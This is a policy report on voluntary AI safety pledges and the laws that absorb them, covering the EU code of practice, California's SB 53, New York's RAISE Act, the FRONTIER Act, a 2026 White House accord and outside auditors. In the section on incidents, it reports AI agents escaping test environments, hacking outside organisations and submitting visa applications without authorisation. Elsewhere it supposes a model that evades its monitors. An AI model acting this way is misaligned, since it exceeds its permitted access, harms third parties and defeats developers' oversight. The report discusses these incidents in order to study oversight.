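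### The case for self-regulation on its merits

The crowding-out argument depends on a law being better than a voluntary pledge, which defenders of self-regulation dispute. They argue that companies know their own models better than legislators do and can rewrite a testing procedure in weeks, while a statute may take years to amend. An early law could require every company to use a test that soon becomes outdated.

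Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a qualified version of this case. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he describes the accord as a path towards a self-regulatory standard and "in many ways a positive step", but says it leaves other questions unanswered. He complained that another voluntary scheme, an unpublished White House testing framework, overlooked the basic question of what the rules were meant to achieve (Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño*).

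In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), about a bill framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, Londoño argues that a federal law could help both consumers and industry, provided it replaced the states' various rules with a single set. On this view, differing state laws are costly and confusing, and even a weak federal law could be an improvement.

Companies' speed and expertise are advantages, especially while researchers are still learning how to test for dangerous capabilities. They help less when a company knows how to make its model safer but would lose money by doing so. A company can also loosen a procedure as quickly as it can improve one. Much of the argument for self-regulation would also apply to a law that set a goal, such as an independent check before each major release, and let experts set and update the technical details.

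### Why the effect is hard to measure

Nobody can observe what Congress would have done in 2023 or 2026 if AI companies had made no pledges. Both sides of the argument also depend on how likely a law was to pass, which cannot be observed. Analysts can count bills and hearings, but members introduce many bills they do not expect to pass.

The larger difficulty is that the same events lead to both pledges and laws. Suppose companies make pledges whenever the public is alarmed about AI, and only then. In an alarmed year, a law has a 60 percent chance of passing without a pledge and a 40 percent chance with one, so a pledge cuts the chance by a third. In a calm year, the chance is 5 percent. An observer would see laws pass in 40 percent of the years with pledges and 5 percent of the years without them, and might wrongly conclude that pledges lead to laws.

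Pledges may appear to delay regulation even if they have no effect. Companies may prefer pledges in countries where legislatures are already deadlocked, because governments there have little else to offer. Those countries would then have many pledges and few laws. The United States since 2025 may be such a case.

The European Union's AI Act provides limited evidence on whether pledges delay regulation. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the EU rely on codes of conduct for the most general AI models instead of imposing strict rules. The final act put legal duties on developers of these models, even though many of them had made voluntary pledges by then. This shows that pledges do not always stop a determined legislature. But the European Commission had proposed the act in 2021, before companies made the pledges, so the case provides little evidence about whether pledges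 can prevent a law from being proposed.

Scholars have also tended to assert that voluntary action crowds out regulation more than they have tested the claim. Kovvali notes in *Stark Choices for Corporate Reform* (2023) that defenders of companies run purely for shareholders have used it to argue against asking companies to reform themselves, although it had received little serious analysis. People can therefore use the claim to demand a law or to excuse companies from acting until one passes.

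Better evidence would have to come from the people who decide whether to pursue a bill. Researchers could tell a random half of a group of legislators' staff about the companies' pledges, ask the whole group to assess the same AI bill, and see whether the half who were told gave it a lower priority. They could also check whether lobbyists cite the pledges when asking legislators to amend a bill, and whether those legislators then drop or weaken the provision the lobbyists objected to.

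## Writing voluntary pledges into law

The European Union and California made safety frameworks part of companies' legal duties in 2025, and a similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027. Legislators can set a minimum that every framework must meet, or they can let each company write its own framework and punish the company for breaking it. These laws combine both approaches, and the American ones rely more on the second.

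### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks, secure them and report serious incidents, but gives few details. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to provide those details. Signing the code is voluntary and, as Stelling and colleagues explain, is a way to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to find another way to show that it meets the same legal duties.

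More than two dozen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list.

The safety chapter borrows the if-then commitments at the core of the companies' own frameworks and adds requirements. All signatories must consider the same four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must define their risk levels in measurable terms, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. Companies still decide how much risk is acceptable, so the code sets minimum standards for the process but mostly holds each company to its own risk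 limits.

Signatories must also assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. According to *Silent Revision*, they must write a changelog that explains how and why they changed the text, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. The public may see much less than the AI Office does. Mistral had still not published the framework it promised at Seoul when the Future of Life Institute graded the company in July 2026, but it could file one privately under the code.

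The duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make models released before then comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will use that power.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main section, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics. Companies' frameworks already commonly covered most of these topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and internal governance.

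The verb "approaches" leaves a company much freedom. The company must describe how it sets thresholds, but the law does not say how strict they should be. It must also describe how it uses outside testers, but could arguably comply by writing that it consults them when it sees a need.

The law adds more procedural requirements than substantive ones. A large developer must review its framework every year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

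Under the 30-day rule, a company could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day that would have failed the old one, and publish the new threshold four weeks later with reasons that do not have to convince anyone.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that breaks its own framework, and only the state's attorney general can sue. A developer counts as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for any of them. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has few sales does not need a framework.

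Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. Legislators narrowed it to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, removed the attorney general's power to update definitions by regulation, and dropped the requirement for independent audits. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an earlier Assembly analysis.

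In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set up state systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These systems could supply the auditors that the state lacked in 2025.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a minimum standard that a company could not have met just by following its own policy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and replace much of the bill with text modelled on California's law.

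The final act still goes further than California's in a few ways. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who must pay towards its costs. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer that fails to file a disclosure statement with the office can owe $1,000 a day. But New York, like California, mostly holds companies to what they write in their own frameworks.

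### The incentive to promise less

If a company can be punished for breaking its framework but can choose most of what the framework says, it has a reason to write one that is hard to break. A regulator can check whether a company spent 20 expert-days testing a model, but would struggle to prove that the testing was not "appropriate".

The law can still do good even if companies respond by promising less. Suppose a company voluntarily promises 20 days of testing before each release but completes only 60 percent of them because of deadlines. The threat of a fine raises that share to 95 percent.

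| | Days promised | Share carried out | Days of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Enforceable, same text | 20 | 95% | 19 |
| Enforceable, company halves the promise | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Enforceable, with a legal minimum of 15 days | 15 | 95% | 14.25 |

Enforcement makes testing more thorough as long as the company still promises at least 12.7 days of it. Below that, the loss from the weaker promise outweighs the gain from better compliance. A legal minimum prevents this if legislators set it high enough.

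California's fines alone are probably too small to make companies rewrite their frameworks much. If a company releases four models a year, has a 10 percent chance of breaking its framework each time, and pays the full $1 million for half of its violations, its expected fines are $200,000 a year. The larger risk is that a proven violation might also lead to lost customers and private lawsuits. If those cost another $50 million, the expected cost would be about $10 million a year, and the company's lawyers would check every "will" in the framework much more carefully. European fines create a stronger incentive to rewrite, but the European code also gives companies less room to be vague.

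Companies also had other reasons to write vaguely. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks they scored used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development. Most of the companies had written their frameworks before California's law took effect. The researchers also noted that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

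### Frameworks since the laws took effect

If the new liability had strongly encouraged vaguer promises, companies should have loosened a larger share of their terms after 1 January 2026. *Silent Revision* provides a rough test. Among existing commitments that companies changed, the share they weakened, removed or relocated was 78 percent before that date and 72 percent after it. Counting new commitments as changes too, the share fell from 58 to 41 percent, though without Meta's unusually long list of additions it would have fallen only to 52 percent. (The duty to justify changes did not make companies' accounts more complete, since the strict silent revision rate rose from 60 to 67 percent.)

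Different companies revised their frameworks in the two periods, so a fairer comparison uses the three that did so in both.

| Company | Weakened share of changed commitments, before 2026 | From January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 47 of 57 (82%) | 56 of 60 (93%) |
| Google DeepMind | 17 of 23 (74%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| xAI | 19 of 32 (59%) | 24 of 34 (71%) |

Two shares rose and one fell, so there is no clear pattern. The dates also make the comparison less reliable, because companies knew about both the European code and California's law months before January 2026 and could have revised their frameworks early.

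In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's law, and said its separate Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Two months later it removed its promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Fear of California's penalty for breaking a framework is a poor explanation for that change, because the penalty probably does not apply to the voluntary policy.

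A company can also respond to the incentive by keeping two documents, with modest promises in the one a regulator enforces and ambitious promises in the one nobody enforces. This may be better than deleting the ambitious promises, but the law then does little to make the company keep them. California's ban on misleading statements still gives some protection, because it covers what a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document it appears in.

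The wording of a commitment can change when it moves into a legal document, as one of Anthropic's did. Its voluntary policy used to call for plans to audit its security, which the company expected to include independent testing by renowned experts. Anthropic removed that passage when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the closest text is now in the compliance framework, which describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The new wording is less specific about who does the testing, but it is arguably firmer because it describes something the company already does, whereas the old text promised only to develop plans.

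### The first alleged violation

In February 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

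OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law. The Midas Project responded that the company should have cleared up any ambiguity before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

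The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law. Neither The Midas Project nor OpenAI's customers can sue under SB 53 themselves. The attorney general's office is hiring more AI experts, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), but the xAI investigation is about sexualised images, not a safety framework.

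The dispute illustrates the incentive, though it does not prove that OpenAI broke the law. The unclear sentence gave the company a defence it would not have had if the wording had been precise. But the law also gave outsiders a reason to read the sentence closely, and it put more than OpenAI's reputation at stake.

### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would go further than the state laws by having outsiders judge whether a framework is good enough. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The bill would sort frontier model developers into three groups. The revenue and AI spending in the table are totals for the previous three years.

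| Group | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Any | Report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimums, with a yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Have a licensed outside organisation judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

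Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, points out that an auditor would check a large developer only against the framework that the developer had chosen. For very large developers, the adequacy of the framework would matter as well as compliance with it, so vague promises would give them less protection.

Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI backs the bill, and describes it as requiring companies to embed outside evaluators in their development process. The bill's text requires "ongoing assessment" with access to records, staff and systems, and a report at least every six months, but it does not require evaluators to work inside the company.

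The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This definition could permit a lot of risk. If a model brings $100 billion in benefits and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $50 billion, so its safeguards count as adequate. They would count as adequate even if a cheap extra safeguard could halve the risk.

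The evaluators could recommend corrections, and a company that failed to respond could be fined up to $1 million a day. But the bill does not directly penalise a company that responds but refuses to make the correction. Regulators could write rules that require corrections, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing can become "a checkbox exercise" unless companies must also fix what the testers find.

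The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

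### A minimum or a freeze

People who think laws lock in progress can argue that laws limit how far a company can backtrack. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can weaken its framework, but it can't withdraw it or stay silent about a material change. Laws also cover companies that refuse to sign a voluntary pledge. Meta refused to sign the European code, but it can't opt out of SB 53 or the AI Act itself.

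Later laws can also build on earlier ones. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, both require large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The federal bill adds the audits that California's legislators had removed, among other requirements. If the bill passed, a practice that Anthropic began voluntarily in 2023 would have become a legal duty within a few years, with outsiders judging its quality.

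The opposing view is that a law preserves the shallow version of a pledge that companies were willing to accept. The changes to the California and New York bills support this, because legislators dropped several terms that went furthest beyond what companies already did. For companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had detailed frameworks, the final text mainly added paperwork, reporting duties and the threat of a modest fine. It required more change from companies that had no framework.

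Laws can also lock in definitions that become outdated. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If developers need half as many operations each year to reach the same capability, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 0.75 × 10²⁶ in 2028. It would then fall below the threshold, though it would be just as dangerous. Under the federal bill, officials must consider such advances when they review the threshold, but they can only raise it.

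The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* offers a partial remedy by requiring the state's technology department to recommend updates to the main definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Legislators would still have to pass them. The FRONTIER Act is more flexible on the content of frameworks, since a Commerce Department official would set the minimum requirements and review them every year. The official could tighten them as testing improves, but could also set weak requirements and leave them unchanged.

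So far, the laws have done more to keep frameworks in place than to improve them. The European code is a partial exception because it has rules on measurable risk levels and outside evaluation. The American laws could catch up, but only if legislators keep amending them. The FRONTIER Act would stop state legislators from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including safety disclosures, audits and incident reports.

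That trade would tighten the rules for some companies and loosen them for others. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a framework for the first time. A company that earned $600 million last year but spent only $800 million on AI over three years needs a framework under California's law. It would not need one under the federal bill, and California would probably lose the power to require one.

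## Incidents, deadlines and outside inspectors

In 2026 a series of security incidents led six AI companies to sign a new voluntary pledge within months, and in December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. By comparison, American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care four years after Bhopal and made outside certification compulsory only in 2005.

### The hacks that led to a pledge

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Other developers, including Meta, disclosed similar incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. According to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*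 (2026), Google's models also hacked outsiders, and the victims across these incidents included government agencies.

According to a New York Times report that Duball summarises, OpenAI employees raised concerns about the cybersecurity of the company's models months before the Hugging Face hack, and the company did not act on them. Duball also describes a class action accusing OpenAI of violating a Californian computer-fraud law. Companies therefore had legal reasons to control their agents, whether or not they made a pledge.

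The US government had already set up two voluntary schemes that year. An executive order in June let developers give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking, but the agencies could not block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). A White House meeting in early August led to the second scheme, a framework whose text officials kept private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

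On 21 September, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, said that developers of the most advanced AI models should be required to test them and submit to outside review, AFP reports. The United States, China, Britain and France did not join them.

### What six companies signed

On 29 September leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The text is under 400 words long. Mascellino describes four layers of controls that companies building frontier models should set up:

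- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
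- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They set no dates and no penalties.

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the accord and circulated the draft. Zuckerberg called it an accord "that the whole industry could come to". That describes a broad-then-deep start, in which companies join first and the terms tighten later. Starting this way gives the least willing company a large say over the terms.

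Much of the industry still stayed out of the accord. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, but neither company signed. Both companies were among the seven in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* of July 2023. Microsoft's absence is a considerable gap because it develops its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

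The accord did bring in Meta and xAI, which had avoided other outside scrutiny. Neither had filed a report under the G7 system, and Meta had refused to sign the European code of practice. Meta probably found it easier to accept a text that its own chief executive had drafted.

### How far the accord went beyond earlier promises

By September 2026 all six signatories had published safety frameworks. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. In 2023, for instance, companies agreed to have independent experts do some of the testing of new models. A new promise to monitor models for biological and cyber risks therefore added little to existing commitments.

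The accord added more to how companies check themselves. Before it, outside red-teaming, which shows what a model might do, was common, but outside audits of a company's controls were rare. These audits check whether the company would notice if the model did something dangerous, and whether anyone would then act.

The accord's structure resembles American rules for company accounts. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers of public companies to assess their own financial controls, outside auditors to report on those controls at larger companies, and independent directors to oversee the auditors. The accord has similar layers of checks, but it lacks the licensing, shared standards and inspections by a dedicated oversight board that support financial auditing.

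The layers do address what reportedly went wrong at OpenAI. Executives will find it harder to ignore a safety team's warnings if the team can report to directors outside management. But OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024, so this layer may change more at the other companies. A committee also can only act on warnings that reach it.

At Seoul, companies promised to set risk thresholds and to hold back any model they could not keep within them. The accord is shallower in this important respect, since its four layers include no risk limit and no duty to withhold a model. A company could pass every audit with controls that work as designed but allow a great deal of risk.

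Companies can also restrict their own work in ways that no pledge requires. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, Rugaber and colleagues report. After Claude took unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). These decisions are better evidence of changed conduct than signing a pledge, although each company can reverse its decision at any time.

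### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to oversee AI policy. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries among its members. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force.

Another incident prompted the task force's first action. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This went beyond the accord, under which reports go to a company's own board. But California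 and the European Union already required developers to report serious incidents, so the instruction added less than it would have a year earlier.

On 15 October the task force adopted its charter and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The task force has 120 days to complete its own work. If those days are counted from 15 October, the deadline is around 12 February 2027.

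The task force met the six signatories on 3 December, and they agreed to the first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five deadlines.

| Deadline | Commitment | What existed before | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Safety staff at the large developers | Whether the team can stop a release |
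| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI | Who qualifies, what they examine and when they finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Safeguards described in all six frameworks | When the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Each company's own framework | How strict the standards must be |
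| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping the accord | A board safety committee at OpenAI, among others | Whether the public will learn the result |

The last commitment is the weakest. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, so a company whose committee has not met by February can still claim to have kept the commitment.

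Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report from the news site Semafor that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That seems right, because a company can delay indefinitely without breaking a promise that has no deadline. But how much depth a deadline adds depends on what the company would have done without it. Suppose one signatory would have hired an auditor at the end of September 2027 anyway, and the deadline makes it do so nine months earlier. If an audit takes six months, its first results could come by the end of June 2027 instead of the end of March 2028. But nobody has set a date for finishing an audit, so the company could sign a contract in December 2026 and ask the auditor to start work in September 2027, in which case the deadline would have changed only the date on the contract.

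The order of the deadlines is another problem, because companies must hire auditors a month before they must have any standards for the auditors to check. An auditor could use that month to object to weak standards, but it could also help write the standards and then have to judge its own work. The standards may be only days old when the board committees meet, so the committees' first reviews can show that the teams and documents exist, but probably not that the controls work.

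Companies face no penalty under the accord for missing a date, but the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can sue companies for deceiving the public. It has already used that power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In such a case, the commission would find it easier to prove that a company had no auditor on 31 December than that it had neglected an undated promise. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force.

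### What makes an auditor independent

The accord uses the word "independent" without defining it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the text does not say who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise even if one had a thorough examination and the other a brief review of a few favourable topics. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties, publish their methods and state what they left out. Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from demand for accredited auditors, but the gaps she describes are real.

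There is good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and arranged checks on some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

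The signatories could copy this arrangement without a law by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign an approved auditor to each company. Each company now chooses and pays its own auditor, much as forest owners do with the people who certify their timber. The Gujarat auditors could also compare a measurable quantity with a legal limit. AI auditors will check each company against its own standards, so even an honest auditor could approve a weak system.

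The accord also doesn't require companies to publish audit results. If an audit goes badly, the board will hear about it, but customers and rivals may not. A company could announce good results and keep bad ones private, in which case outsiders would learn little from the announcements.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had let in outside assessors before they agreed to the December deadlines. Their chief executives had promised such access in September, before the accord. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, the organisation that introduced the idea of safety frameworks, had employee-like access to the company. OpenAI followed in mid-November through agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms below come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*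 (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | Not defined |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently | Not required |
| Company's control over the text | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays | Not defined |

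Both arrangements are more definite than the accord, particularly about publication. Anthropic's gives METR more freedom to follow a problem into other parts of the company. An assessor with a fixed scope may see signs of trouble there and have no right to investigate. But OpenAI has four assessors with different skills, who may find problems that a single organisation would miss. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

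Redactions and delays can be reasonable. If an assessor finds that outsiders could steal a model's weights, publishing the details before the company fixes the flaw would help thieves. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it for this reason. But a delay can also withhold a finding when it matters most. If an assessor discovers in March that a model evades its monitors, and the company releases the model in April but the report appears in June, customers would learn about the problem two months after they started using the model. Barring a company from releasing a model while it delays a report on that model would remove much of the temptation to misuse delays.

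Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but the comparison is only partly apt. Bank examiners work for the government, so a bank cannot ask them to leave, and their agencies can order it to change its practices. METR has neither advantage, but it can publish its findings, while bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

METR's work at both companies could also provide some of the evidence about rivals that conditional pledges depend on, without revealing trade secrets. But the same small organisation would then be checking two competitors, either of which can refuse to renew its access. METR also has a stake in the success of safety frameworks because it has promoted them from the beginning. This conflict of interest is milder than auditing controls it had designed, but by Desai's standard METR should still disclose it.

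By this report's definition of depth, the December deadline for hiring an auditor requires little of Anthropic or OpenAI if their existing assessors qualify, but more of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

### A standards body for the industry

A shared standards body could settle some of the questions the accord leaves open. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026, and by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing it, Rubio-Licht reports. Hassabis wanted a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines them and can fine or expel them.

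FINRA has power because the law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Developers could leave a voluntary AI body, as they can leave the accord. AFP quotes Elon Musk's comment that the executives in the accord had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", which would apply to a voluntary body too.

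Even a voluntary body could usefully approve auditors, set a minimum scope for audits and run the common fund suggested above. It could also give companies one set of tests, so that outsiders could compare the results. Miranda Bogen told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluation also needs a clear division of responsibilities and ways to inform people outside the company when a model fails. Rules on both would add depth that neither the accord nor the December deadlines provide.

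### Whether the pressure lasts

Research on earlier disasters suggests that public pressure usually fades. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which people notice a problem after an alarming event, discover how much it would cost to solve, and gradually lose interest. Individuals seem to behave similarly. Justin Gallagher found in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) that Americans buy more flood insurance in the year after a flood, but the number of policies then falls steadily back to its old level.

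Anthony Downs also observed that institutions created at the height of public concern often outlast it. One example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirement that public companies have an outsider audit their financial controls. The law scholar John Coffee has described financial regulation as a "sine curve" that rises after a crash and falls once people stop paying attention. Officials repeatedly postponed the audit requirement for small companies, and Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted some companies with low revenue. But large companies still have these audits more than twenty years after Enron collapsed.

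A disaster also seems to change policy more when somebody has a proposal ready. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the politics of oil spills, nuclear accidents, earthquakes and hurricanes, and stressed the role of organised groups that can use an event to press for change. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for well over a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and it passed a law the next year. Outside audits of AI companies were also a familiar idea by September 2026. California's legislators had included them in a bill in 2025 and then removed them.

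AI differs from oil shipping in how often it has had incidents lately. Suppose each incident adds 100 units of public attention, attention halves every three months, and companies agree to new steps only while it is above 50. With one incident a year, attention stays above 50 for a little over three months of each year. With one every two months, it never falls below 50. This model assumes that the tenth incident alarms people as much as the first, but people may get used to incidents. Companies could also report fewer incidents if each report brought a new demand.

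The events of 2026 fit this picture so far. The Hugging Face hack and similar incidents preceded the accord, and another incident prompted the task force's first instruction. But these events show only that companies will agree to new procedures while attention is high. Nobody yet knows whether a signatory will delay a profitable model because its auditor objects.

The dates in December and January may keep some attention on the companies even if no new incident occurs, because journalists can ask each one whether it has hired an auditor. But the companies haven't agreed to any dates after 31 January, and the Seoul deadline had little effect once it passed. The task force's report is due soon after the January deadline, which gives officials a chance to set dates for completing the audits and publishing the results.
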